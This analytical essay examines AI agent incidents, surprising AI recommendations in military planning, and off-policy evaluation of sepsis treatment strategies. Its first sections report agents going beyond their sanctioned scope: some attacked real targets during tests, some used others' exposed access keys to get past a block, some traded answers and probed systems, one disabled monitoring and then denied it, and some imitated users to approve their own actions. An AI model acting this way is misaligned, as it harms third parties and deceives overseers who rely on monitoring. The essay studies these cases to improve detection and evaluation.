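AISI attributes the behaviour partly to a mistake in the prompt, which in a number of runs implied that the task had no solution within its intended scope. But in some other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside that scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such an instruction. It could not yet say how far the agents treated their targets as real people or as parts of a fictional exercise, which is harder to determine because models can sometimes recognise a test.

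AISI knew that agents explore routes their operators don't intend, but writes that this activity occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough as models improved. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) says he had already been calling this "genie behavior". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the day AISI published its findings.

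### A question about a zoo

The agents in these tests attacked the wrong thing, which may be unsurprising because they had been asked to attack something. Agents on the cloud service of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had a much more innocent task. They had to find out which entrance most visitors to a park, museum or zoo use, according to Amap, a navigation service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. Tencent was using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and presumably expected them to browse the web in the ordinary way.

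When Amap blocked automated requests from AI agents, the agents tried other ways to reach its data, and a few used access keys that other people had left exposed online. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October 2026, most of which failed. One successful attempt, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*, found that 71% of Amap users going to Chengdu Zoo arrive at the North Gate. The harm seems to have been small. Requests made with one exposed key returned real data, and it is not publicly known whose account paid for the requests.

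Swarmchasers, a loose group of researchers who look for traces of AI agents on public websites, brought the attempts to light. The group had already followed up a report that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, were using a public wiki to trade answers on a timed test. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the group's members traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. In the Tencent case, they also contacted the agents and invited a *New York Times* reporter to question them. According to Mint's column, the agents said they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. This explanation fits the task, but an agent's description of its own motives is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

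Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" and said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026) finds this accurate but incomplete, because the evaluation may have asked for data that only Amap displays. An agent that respected the block would then have had to report that it could not answer. If the evaluation gave no credit for that, it favoured agents that kept trying.

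Readers of the news could have foreseen this kind of behaviour, if not the specific case. On 23 September, five days before the attempts began, the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of agents that tried to get round restrictions while collecting data for ordinary tasks. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) lists their targets as a university's digital library, a public data site and an Australian health statistics agency. Mint's columnist had also written that rogue behaviour from Chinese agents was only a matter of time.

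### Counting cases

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from AISI, has collected reports of such behaviour since November 2025. It counts cases with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour, such as an agent that imitates its user's writing to approve its own actions. By late August it had recorded more than 1,600 cases in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). A column in Mint gave the same total in November, but it was probably repeating the earlier figure, since cases are unlikely to have stopped after July alone produced more than 300, almost twice as many as June.

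The Observatory finds its cases in posts on the social network X, mostly by software developers describing their own work. Somebody has to notice the behaviour, recognise that it matters and write about it in public. Roughly,

recorded cases = uses of agents × incidents per use × share of incidents that people post.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows the first number, and nobody knows the last. Three hundred cases would be 3 per million in 100 million uses, but 3 per 100 million in 10 billion uses. The trend is uncertain for the same reason. If people used agents 40% more in July than in June and were also 40% more likely to post about an incident, the count would rise by 96% (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96) even if agents misbehaved no more often. Something like this may well have happened, because the Hugging Face incident was in the news from the middle of July.

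The Observatory says that its figures probably understate the problem. This is reasonable for the number of incidents, because most people don't post about their software's faults, but it doesn't mean that the rate is high or rising. Individual entries can also be less reliable than the total suggests. Eastern Eye, for example, wrongly says that the agent in the gym-booking case secured its user a place in the class.

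Tommy Shaffer-Shane, a policy manager at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argues that the cases disprove the idea that such behaviour happens only in tests. The data can support that conclusion, which requires only a few well-documented cases. Calculating how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use would require companies to publish both the number of incidents they detect and the number of tasks their agents carry out. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), like most coverage, reports only incident counts.

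### Were these events unpredictable?

Mint's columnist describes the incidents as computer systems "behaving in ways we can't anticipate or control", which is true of the particular target and route in each case but much less true of the kind of behaviour. For example, if each of 122 independent runs had a 2% chance of including an action outside the rules, the chance of at least one such run would be 1 − 0.98¹²², or about 91%. But if an agent looking for an open-source project to attack were equally likely to choose any of a million, a forecaster would have a one-in-a-million chance of naming the target in advance.

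"Agents may find loopholes" fits nearly every incident, including the airline ticket, so forecasters don't deserve much credit when that prediction comes true. Predicting how severe an incident will be and when it will happen is a better test of foresight, and even specialists did badly at this. AISI was surprised by the severity of what it saw. One of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had studied such risks professionally, yet she titled her essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

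Between the general class and the exact event, there was also a more useful forecast to make, about the conditions in which trouble was likely. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The ratio

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

means that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents stuck on hard tasks also kept working for longer, which gave them more time to find the board, so difficulty may not account for all of the difference. But AISI's faulty prompts and Amap's blocked pages point the same way. An agent that has no permitted route to success, and no reward for stopping, is a likely source of forbidden routes. ROME fits this pattern less well, since nothing in its developers' account suggests that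 its tasks were impossible.

In OpenAI's case, even some details of the event were predictable by the end of May, because agents had already found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. When the company later searched its training records, it found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its systems had become more frequent during a training run. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether misbehaviour emerged suddenly and whether particular training runs reinforced it. Developers could notice a gradual rise if they checked for it during training and not only afterwards.

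Detection was poor in all four harmful or potentially harmful cases. A firewall detected ROME, general security monitoring detected the agents at OpenAI and AISI, and outsiders discovered those on Tencent's cloud. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Institute for Security and Technology, December 2026), Verma argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what the systems can do.

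Some failures happen because a rule isn't enforced, even though the risk was foreseen. Mint's November column describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told not to disable monitoring while it modified some software, but removed the monitoring anyway and then denied it.

After its own incident, AISI plans to tighten limits on internet access, monitor tests while they run, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. It can make these changes without knowing which project or person an agent might target. Hugging Face was in a worse position because it did not run the test, had no say in the safeguards, and could not fix undiscovered flaws in its own systems.

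## Surprising recommendations in military planning

The agents in the incidents at OpenAI and AISI acted before anyone could review their plans. Armed forces also want systems that only recommend actions and leave the decision to an officer. This is safer only if the officer can tell good advice from bad, which is hardest when the advice is surprising.

### Head-on attacks in a simulated dogfight

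In 2020, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had eight teams build AI pilots for a simulated F-16 fighter. The AI pilots competed over three days in August. The winner, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger.

DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, attribute Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate head-on gun attacks. A US Navy squadron commander explains in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that training rules prohibit these shots because the aircraft could easily collide. Most pilots therefore never get into the habit of trying them, and would probably miss if they did. The target is in gun range for about three seconds, during which the pilot must judge direction, range and lead, and also get out of the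 way. If each aircraft flies at 200 metres a second, the gap between them shrinks by 1,200 metres in that time. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, writes that the agent learned this tactic by itself, without anyone programming it.

Scharre gives the score against Banger as 15–0, but DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) and Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final, both give it as 5–0. The larger number probably comes from counting shots, since the Navy commander credits the AI with 15 valid uses of its gun over the five fights and Banger with none. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the head-on attacks. He survived the first few passes only in the fifth fight, which he also lost.

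The simulation gave the AI perfect information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. In a real fight, the AI would have to estimate its opponent's position from imperfect sensors. The simulated aircraft also fought only with guns and had no rules of engagement. The simulation helped Banger in one way, because flying with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick meant feeling no g-forces. The last fight included a long turn at nine times the force of gravity, which would have been exhausting in a real cockpit.

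Nobody could die in the simulation. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Heron's agent scored 213 kills against other programs and died 16 times. A pilot with a 16 in 229 chance of dying in each fight would have a slightly less than even chance of surviving ten. An air force might accept those odds for an uncrewed aircraft but would be reluctant to ask a person to accept them. The training rule exists to keep pilots alive, so the success of an agent with no pilot to protect doesn't show that the rule was a mistake.

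DARPA has since put AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights in which the safety pilots on board never had to take over, though the Air Force won't say who won the dogfights. Engineers can test dogfighting tactics this way because fights are short and repeatable, but they can't test the plan for a whole campaign like this.

### Simpson's argument

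Simpson is mainly concerned with planning. In a military headquarters, the staff develop several alternative plans, called courses of action, and the commander chooses one. Simpson expects AI systems to contribute to this work and show what he calls unpredictable brilliance, meaning highly effective choices that experts would not have made. Many of a system's recommendations would match what officers would have chosen or improve on it slightly, while others would look wasteful or dangerous. Simpson, who builds his case on Move 37, thinks the greatest military advantage probably lies in the recommendations that look wasteful or dangerous, because they can exploit an enemy's mistakes and throw that enemy off balance.

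He imagines a system that recommends sending a tank into a town where commanders would normally send soldiers on foot. Tanks are vulnerable to infantry in towns, so the plan looks like a blunder. But the system may have calculated that there are probably no enemy infantry in the town, and that only a tank is fast and powerful enough to reach the far side before the enemy finishes fortifying a bridge. The commander may see the recommendation but not these calculations. Because the plan breaks the accepted principles of her profession, she can't use them to judge it.

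Simpson assumes that officers will consider any surprising plan riskier than their own, since otherwise they would have thought of it as a normal option. But officers may not have proposed a plan because it never occurred to them, and may see at once that it is good when someone shows it to them. Simpson's problem concerns plans that still look bad to officers after they have examined them.

Such a plan also shifts risk from some soldiers to others. Suppose the usual plan exposes each soldier in two units of 500 to a 2% risk of death, so that 20 soldiers die on average. The system's plan reduces the risk to 0.5% in one unit and raises it to 3% in the other, for an average of 17.5 deaths. Fewer soldiers die, but the risk to those in the second unit rises by half. Simpson accepts that this may be justified, but points out that the soldiers affected may never know about it.

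If the commander can't assess the plan itself, she can judge it only by the system's general reliability. Measuring that reliability is mainly the job of the people who developed the system, tested it and approved it for operations. Simpson concludes that responsibility moves from the commander to them, as long as she follows their guidance on using it. She also loses any claim to praise, even when the system recommends something ordinary. Sometimes nobody will deserve blame for a bad result, because the people who approved the system had good reason to accept the risk.

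He compares the commander to an operator who holds down a button while a defensive weapon shoots at 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds. The operator is formally in control, but nobody can make 200 decisions a second, so it would be unfair to hold the operator responsible for each shot. He argues that surprise weakens a commander's responsibility in a similar way. The comparison works best when the commander also has very little time. With an hour, she could ask what the plan depends on and send a drone to look for infantry in the town.

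In medicine, a patient may reasonably refuse a treatment that nobody can explain, even if it offers the best chance of recovery. Simpson thinks a military commander has no such freedom. Soldiers accept danger when they join, and in return their commander must expose them only to the risks that the campaign requires. If an AI system's plan will serve the campaign better and reduce the risk to those soldiers and to civilians, and "this is known within their military", Simpson thinks the commander has a duty to follow it, even if nobody can explain it.

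That condition is hard to meet on Simpson's own account. Earlier in the chapter, he writes that nobody can know beforehand whether a surprising plan is less risky than the ones officers would have chosen. In a note, he adds that nobody can know afterwards either, because the other plan was never carried out. These claims are consistent with the condition only if it refers to what the military knows about the system's general record. His argument then depends on whether a good general record is enough to create a duty in a particular case where the commander has doubts.

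### What a good record can hide

Suppose a system has made 1,000 recommendations, and assessors have somehow established that 950 were right. Only 40 of the 1,000 were recommendations that no officer would have suggested, and 15 of those 40 were right. If the system now makes another recommendation of this kind, the relevant figure for its chance of being right is 37.5% (15 out of 40), not the 95% that a commander might infer from the overall record.

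Whether she should follow the system depends on how well the officers' own plans would have done in the same situations. The next table adds invented numbers for the officers' plans.

| Type of recommendation | Number | System right | Officers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the normal human range | 960 | 935 (97%) | 900 (94%) |
| One that no officer would have made | 40 | 15 (38%) | 20 (50%) |
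| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

The system is better than the officers overall, and everyone in the army could know this. But a commander who always complied would be right 950 times, while one who followed her own judgement in the 40 surprising cases and otherwise complied would be right 955 times. So knowing that a system is better in general does not necessarily oblige her to comply every time.

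If the officers would have been right in only 10 of the 40 cases, however, she should follow the system's surprising advice even though it is usually wrong. A count of right and wrong answers also omits the size of the gains and losses. One brilliant success might be worth several failures, unless one of the failures would destroy the army.

Simpson says that a commander can assess a surprising proposal only by the system's general reliability. The table shows that a more specific assessment is possible if somebody records the officers' own choices before showing them the system's answer. The people who certify a system could then report its record on surprising recommendations separately. This would also make the responsibility that Simpson assigns to them more concrete, since they could be at fault for publishing the 95% and leaving out the 37.5%.

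But forty cases are few. If they were a random sample, the system's true success rate on surprising recommendations could easily be anywhere from about 24% to 53%. Narrowing this to within 5 percentage points either way would take about 360 surprising recommendations. If 4% of recommendations are surprising, a headquarters would have to assess 9,000 in total, which would take more than eight years at three a day. Simpson stresses that exercises are not fought against the actual enemy. Methods of war would also have changed by then, as Wiener warned, so the record would be out of date.

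OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games on the internet. Scharre describes another match in which OpenAI let the audience choose the program's characters. The audience chose a bad combination, and the program played poorly, using familiar tactics that didn't suit those characters. Whenever the game's makers added characters or changed the map, OpenAI's engineers had to modify the program. Its record was a good guide to how it would play the game it had practised, but conditions in a war can change in ways a program hasn't practised for.

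The example also assumes that someone can tell which recommendations were right. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which found that few tactical or operational models had been adequately validated, other than those based on physics. Engineers can fire a missile and compare its path with the prediction. There are far fewer uprisings or invasions to learn from, and an enemy hides its most valuable capabilities and may plant false information. More data can't remove all the uncertainty either, just as someone who has tossed a fair coin a million times knows its odds but still can't predict the next toss.

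Probasco and colleagues recommend wording a system's results carefully. Saying that unrest followed in 90% of the past cases in which certain signs appeared is more informative than predicting "a 90% chance of an uprising", because the reader can ask how many cases there were and how similar they are to this one. A planning system could likewise show the commander that 15 of its last 40 recommendations of this kind were right.

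### Requiring independent systems to agree

*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) proposes a way to judge a surprising plan without understanding it. It begins with Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg in the American Civil War. Grant decided to leave his supply lines, march his army deep into enemy territory and attack the city from behind. His subordinate William Sherman thought this reckless and expected defeat, but he did his part, and the city fell. Hill and Blair expect commanders to feel about AI plans as Sherman did about Grant's. Sherman, however, knew Grant and had reasons to trust him. The example is also affected by selection bias, because reckless plans that fail are seldom remembered as misunderstood genius.

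Hill and Blair don't think explanations will solve the problem. A system can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its recommendation, and officers in a battle have no time to investigate. Probasco and colleagues report evidence that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. But an explanation can be useful even if it isn't the real reason for the recommendation. If the explanation is that the plan depends on the town being free of enemy infantry, a patrol can check the town for them.

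Hill and Blair model their proposal on how artillery crews check their aim. Before a gun fires, two people or machines separately calculate where to aim it, and it fires only if their answers match closely enough. Similarly, they would give the same military problem to several AI systems built independently, perhaps with different algorithms or training data. If the systems made similar recommendations, the plan would go to the commander, who would have good reason to trust it. If they disagreed, people would investigate, just as gunners use a missed shot to correct their aim. The disagreement might reveal a bias in one system or a fault in its data. The comparison would run at machine speed, so people would have to step in only when the systems disagreed.

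The proposal depends on the systems making different mistakes. Suppose that three systems are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1% of cases, even if we assume that their wrong answers always match. Now suppose that in 4% of cases, a false intelligence report misleads all three in the same way, and that in the remaining cases each is independently wrong 6.25% of the time. Each is still wrong 10% of the time in total. But all three are now wrong together in about

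0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625³ = 4.02%

of cases, which is 40 times as often. Adding more systems would reduce only the second term, so even a hundred of them would agree on the wrong plan at least 4% of the time.

Independently built systems can easily share errors of this kind. They may receive reports from the same sensors, train in the same simulator and be trained on the same books about past wars. Checks on artillery calculations have the same weakness, since two clerks who start from the same wrong target location will agree on where to aim. An enemy can also deliberately cause a shared error by deceiving the sensors that all the systems rely on. Agreement between systems is therefore good evidence against a fault in one of them, but much weaker evidence against a fault in their shared information.

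A good plan can also fail the check because only one system finds it. Suppose each of the three systems independently has a 20% chance of finding a particular brilliant plan. At least one of them will find it in 48.8% of cases, but all three will find it in only 0.8%. If the rule requires all three to agree, it will block the plan about 98% of the time when at least one system finds it. If two are enough, it will still block the plan about 79% of the time. Ordinary plans pass much more easily because every system has learned them. The check therefore tends to remove the surprising plans that Hill and Blair want commanders to be able to use.

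Under the proposal, people would examine a plan when the systems disagree, rather than reject it automatically. But the argument for the proposal starts from the claim that people can't understand the most creative plans quickly enough to judge them, which is what this review would require. Disagreement also may not mean that anything is wrong. A campaign may have several good plans that look nothing alike, whereas in artillery there is one correct place to aim, within a small tolerance.

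Making the systems more different from each other reduces shared errors, but also makes them less likely to find the same unusual plan. Having the other systems assess the plan, rather than devise it themselves, could ease this conflict. If each of the other two recognises the brilliant plan as good 70% of the time, both will approve it 49% of the time, compared with a 4% chance that both would also have found it. Checking a plan is often easier than finding it, but if all the systems share a false report or a faulty simulator, checking gives no protection because they would all approve the same mistake.

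### Language models on the staff

So far, the plans that language models have produced in staff exercises look quite different from Simpson's tank. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI product. In one exercise, Donovan ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 18 July, a team of staff officers planning for a conflict in the Pacific asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this about 30 minutes into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the first suggestion had anchored the team's thinking, so people kept returning to it even after they had reason to drop it. The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

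The other exercise, on 1 July, asked Army strategists in training to respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. They ended up with a much less aggressive policy than the one Donovan had first recommended. The lead instructor noticed that neither their proposals nor the model's output mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can only extend patterns from their training data and can't reason about situations without precedent.

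One omission in one exercise can't support such a general claim. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the students missed it too, although they can presumably reason about new situations. OpenAI has also released much more capable models since GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they report no comparison with similar teams that worked without a model. The exercises do show that a staff can defer to a flawed plan in conditions like these, but they don't show how often this happens.

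The Pacific plan failed because it ignored a constraint that any staff officer could have checked, and it got through because it looked normal. Simpson's argument calls for people to examine any recommendation that no officer would have made. That safeguard would not have caught this plan, so such errors need a different one.

People can also err by trusting a system too little. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and lost time questioning the system's logic. Whether people defer or hesitate may depend on their rank, how much time they have and how familiar the advice sounds. Neither exercise could separate the effects of these factors.

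Training individual officers may not be enough, because organisations also change how they use a system. Probasco and colleagues cite reports about Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel used to help select targets. Reportedly, people reviewed the results extensively before October 2023 but stopped reviewing each target afterwards. If that is accurate, an assessment of how the systems were used before the change would be of little help in judging their use after it. Probasco and colleagues recommend that units recertify frequently, and that commanders set conditions in advance for when to stop using a system.

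Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before they consult a model, so that its first answer doesn't anchor them. If planners also wrote down their own plan at that point, there would be a record of what they would have done without the model. Over time, an army could use these records to work out how often the model's surprising recommendations were right.

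## Estimating the effect of an action nobody has taken

An army can record a machine's recommendations alongside its officers' plans, but it will see only what happened under the plan it carried out. Hospitals have the same problem but much better records. Intensive care units record the condition, doses and survival of thousands of patients. Off-policy evaluation uses records like these, made while clinicians followed their own judgement, to estimate how patients would have done under a different strategy. Researchers need it because, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out, trying a new strategy on patients can be infeasible or unethical.

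Much of this work concerns sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors try to restore circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. They often disagree about how much of each to give. They may have to decide again every few hours for days, and learn only at the end whether the patient survives.

### Weighting the records

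The basic method is importance weighting. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the formula as

estimated value = (1/N) × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N),

where N is the number of patients, R is a patient's outcome and w is the weight of that patient's record. The weight is a product over all the decisions made for the patient:

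w = Π [ p_new(*a*|*s*) / p_clinicians(*a*|*s*) ].

For each decision, the fraction is the probability that the new strategy would take the recorded action *a* for a patient in condition *s*, divided by the probability that clinicians would take it.

Suppose clinicians decided once, for each of 1,000 similar patients, whether to give a drug. They gave it to 200 patients, and 150 of those survived. The new strategy would give the drug to everyone. To make the 200 treated patients represent all 1,000, each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each untreated patient gets 0. The estimated survival rate under the new strategy is then 5 × 150 / 1,000 = 75%.

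The method works poorly when there are many decisions in a row, because a record counts fully only if the clinicians happened to follow the new strategy at every one.

| Clinicians' probability of taking the new strategy's action | Records that follow it for ten decisions |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.05 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 0 | none |

At 0.2, a hospital with 17,000 records has about a 0.2% chance of having any matching record. If it has one, that record gets a weight of 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. If the outcome in that record scored 100, the maximum, the estimate would be about 57,000. The formula is right on average over many hypothetical hospitals, but that doesn't help a single hospital make its decision.

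Statisticians say that two strategies overlap to the extent that each sometimes takes the other's actions. If clinicians never take the new strategy's action, there is no overlap, and the records are compatible with any result from everyone surviving to everyone dying. Only further assumptions can narrow that range. Unanticipated strategies are especially likely to have little or no overlap with what clinicians do. If clinicians chose a treatment as rarely as Google thought people would play Move 37, it would appear only once or twice in 17,000 single decisions.

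The clinicians' probabilities are also estimates, because a record shows what a doctor did but not how likely the doctor was to do it. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, warns that the result depends critically on getting these probabilities right. If the true probability is 0.2 at each of ten decisions and the analyst uses 0.25, the final weight will be about a ninth of what it should be.

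### The patients who match

Gottesman and colleagues used the records of 19,275 sepsis patients to measure this problem. A program learned to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours, and the team set aside 3,855 of the patients to evaluate it. On average, only 25 of those 3,855 had received the program's recommended treatment throughout. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even always choosing the doctors' most common treatment would have matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

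A common remedy, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of possible outcomes, but if only one patient's record matches the strategy, the estimate is just that patient's outcome. When the team used a version of this method, the strategy that scored best was never to give either drug. Only patients who had received neither drug counted towards its score, and they were the least ill.

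In an example of the optimizer's curse, the learning program tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried, looked better.

An analyst can misjudge a treatment when doctors' reasons for giving it are also linked to the outcome, even if each patient needs only one decision and records are plentiful. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth, from 5% to 4% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors give it to 100 of 1,000 mild cases and 900 of 1,000 severe ones. Among the 1,000 treated patients, 364 die, compared with 95 of the 1,000 untreated, so the drug appears to increase deaths. An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can correct for this. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) warns that without such a correction,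 an analyst might conclude that never treating anyone is a good policy. No statistical test can confirm that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors and the outcome.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment strategy from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 intensive care admissions from one American teaching hospital. The program sorted patients into 750 states and recommended one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. Its training rewarded survival at 90 days and penalized death. The team built 500 versions, kept the one with the best worst-case estimate, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals.

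On a scale from −100 to +100, the median value estimated by weighted importance sampling was 84.5 for the AI's strategy and 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. On average, the AI recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients at the other hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the AI's advice. The team also reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Using separate test data protected against choosing one of the 500 versions because it had scored well by chance, but not against a bias that both databases shared.

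Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's five authors, had questioned both kinds of evidence five months earlier. They plotted death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a strategy recommended. Their learned strategy produced a U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the doses matched. Random doses and no treatment at all also produced this pattern. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which makes a large gap look dangerous whatever the strategy. The team also found that rerunning a simpler version of the method from a different random start recommended the same treatment only 26% of the time.

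Jeter and colleagues (2019) criticised the system in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, partly because giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' decisions under the same kind of evaluation. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that this happens because the estimate for giving no drugs keeps only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This shows that its strategy isn't a disguised form of no treatment, but it doesn't show whether the patients who happened to match its advice were typical.

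The reply also stresses that the AI could choose only treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. This precaution is sensible for a single decision, but a series of ordinary doses can add up to a course of treatment that no patient has ever had. If the recommended dose had a 5% chance of being given at each of ten decisions, only about one record in 10 trillion would match all ten. Komorowski and colleagues had never claimed that the system was ready for patients, and they wrote that it would need prospective testing, on new patients as they arrive.

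Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used old records to check how often the AI Clinician would make any of four decisions that experts consider dangerous, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Out of 984,269 decisions, doctors had made 21,489 of these dangerous ones. The AI Clinician would have made 20,079, and a version retrained with penalties for them would have made 18,929. This check doesn't require estimating survival, but it covers only the dangers that the experts thought to list.

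The same paper values the original AI strategy at 99.5 and the doctors' at 0. If it uses the 2018 scale, almost no patients would die under the AI's strategy and about half would die under the doctors'. The actual death rate in the 2018 development hospital was 19%. Such extreme figures suggest that something is wrong with the estimate.

Imperial College London then moved towards current patients with *AI Clinician XP1* (2022), the protocol for a study in shadow mode, in which a system makes recommendations that nobody acts on. According to a trial listing on Syfrah, off-duty doctors reviewed the recommendations, and a second study, XP2, would run the system at the bedside in four intensive care units. XP2 was to ask doctors whether they agreed with each dose and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it, according to MedPath. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy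 of the official registry entry, lists 64 participants and a planned finish in June 2023, with no update since February 2023. Imperial doesn't appear to have published results from either study, and neither was designed to test whether the advice saves lives.

A model's good average result can hide worse results for some patients. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a different sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Using importance weighting, they estimated its value at 3.0 points above the doctors' overall, but 3.0 points below for patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. The margin of error for the second estimate was wide enough to include a small benefit.

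The team then gave 228 critical care doctors up to six difficult cases each, after five experts had rated every possible treatment. Doctors without help chose a treatment rated optimal 47.1% of the time. Doctors who saw the model's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Always following the recommendation would have achieved 31.8%. When the advice was poor, many doctors chose a similar but better treatment, which an evaluation of the model alone would have missed. However, the ratings measured expert opinion rather than patient survival, and a panel would presumably mark down a treatment that broke its rules of thumb, even if the treatment worked well.

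### Assumptions that fill the gap

When the records contain no one who received a treatment, an analyst can extrapolate from similar treatments. This assumes that the pattern continues. Suppose survival is 70%, 74% and 78% at doses of 1, 2 and 3. The straight line 66 + 4d fits these perfectly and predicts 86% at a dose of 5. The curve

66 + 4d − (d − 1)(d − 2)(d − 3)

fits them just as perfectly and predicts 62%. No amount of further data at the first three doses would help to choose between them. Knowledge of the drug might, since many drugs help up to a point and then do harm.

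Such knowledge can go into a causal or physical model. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) combined reinforcement learning for sepsis with a mechanistic model of the body. This approach relies on the equations including every important effect of the action and still holding outside the range where people have checked them. A model of the circulation might correctly predict that a drug will raise blood pressure but miss the damage the drug does elsewhere. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues cite evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can lead to worse survival later.

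Researchers can run a strategy from beginning to end in a simulator if they assume that simulated patients respond as real ones would. Komorowski and colleagues generated 2.5 million virtual patients and treated them as doctors had treated the real ones. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. The match is excellent, but it tests the simulator only on the doctors' own strategy, for which it had the most data. A new strategy involves combinations of condition and treatment that are rare or absent in the data.

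Gottesman and colleagues found a large gap when they used a model learned from records to evaluate a new strategy. In their scoring, the value of a strategy is roughly

0.95^T × 100 × (1 − 2m),

where T is the average number of four-hour periods a patient stays and m is the death rate. With a stay of 13 periods and the actual death rate of 21%, the doctors' value is about 30. If nobody died, it would be about 50. The model gave the new strategy about 70, which would require no deaths and stays of about half the usual length. Since no hospital has used the strategy, nobody knows its true value, but the model was at least 20 points too optimistic unless the strategy really did send patients home much sooner.

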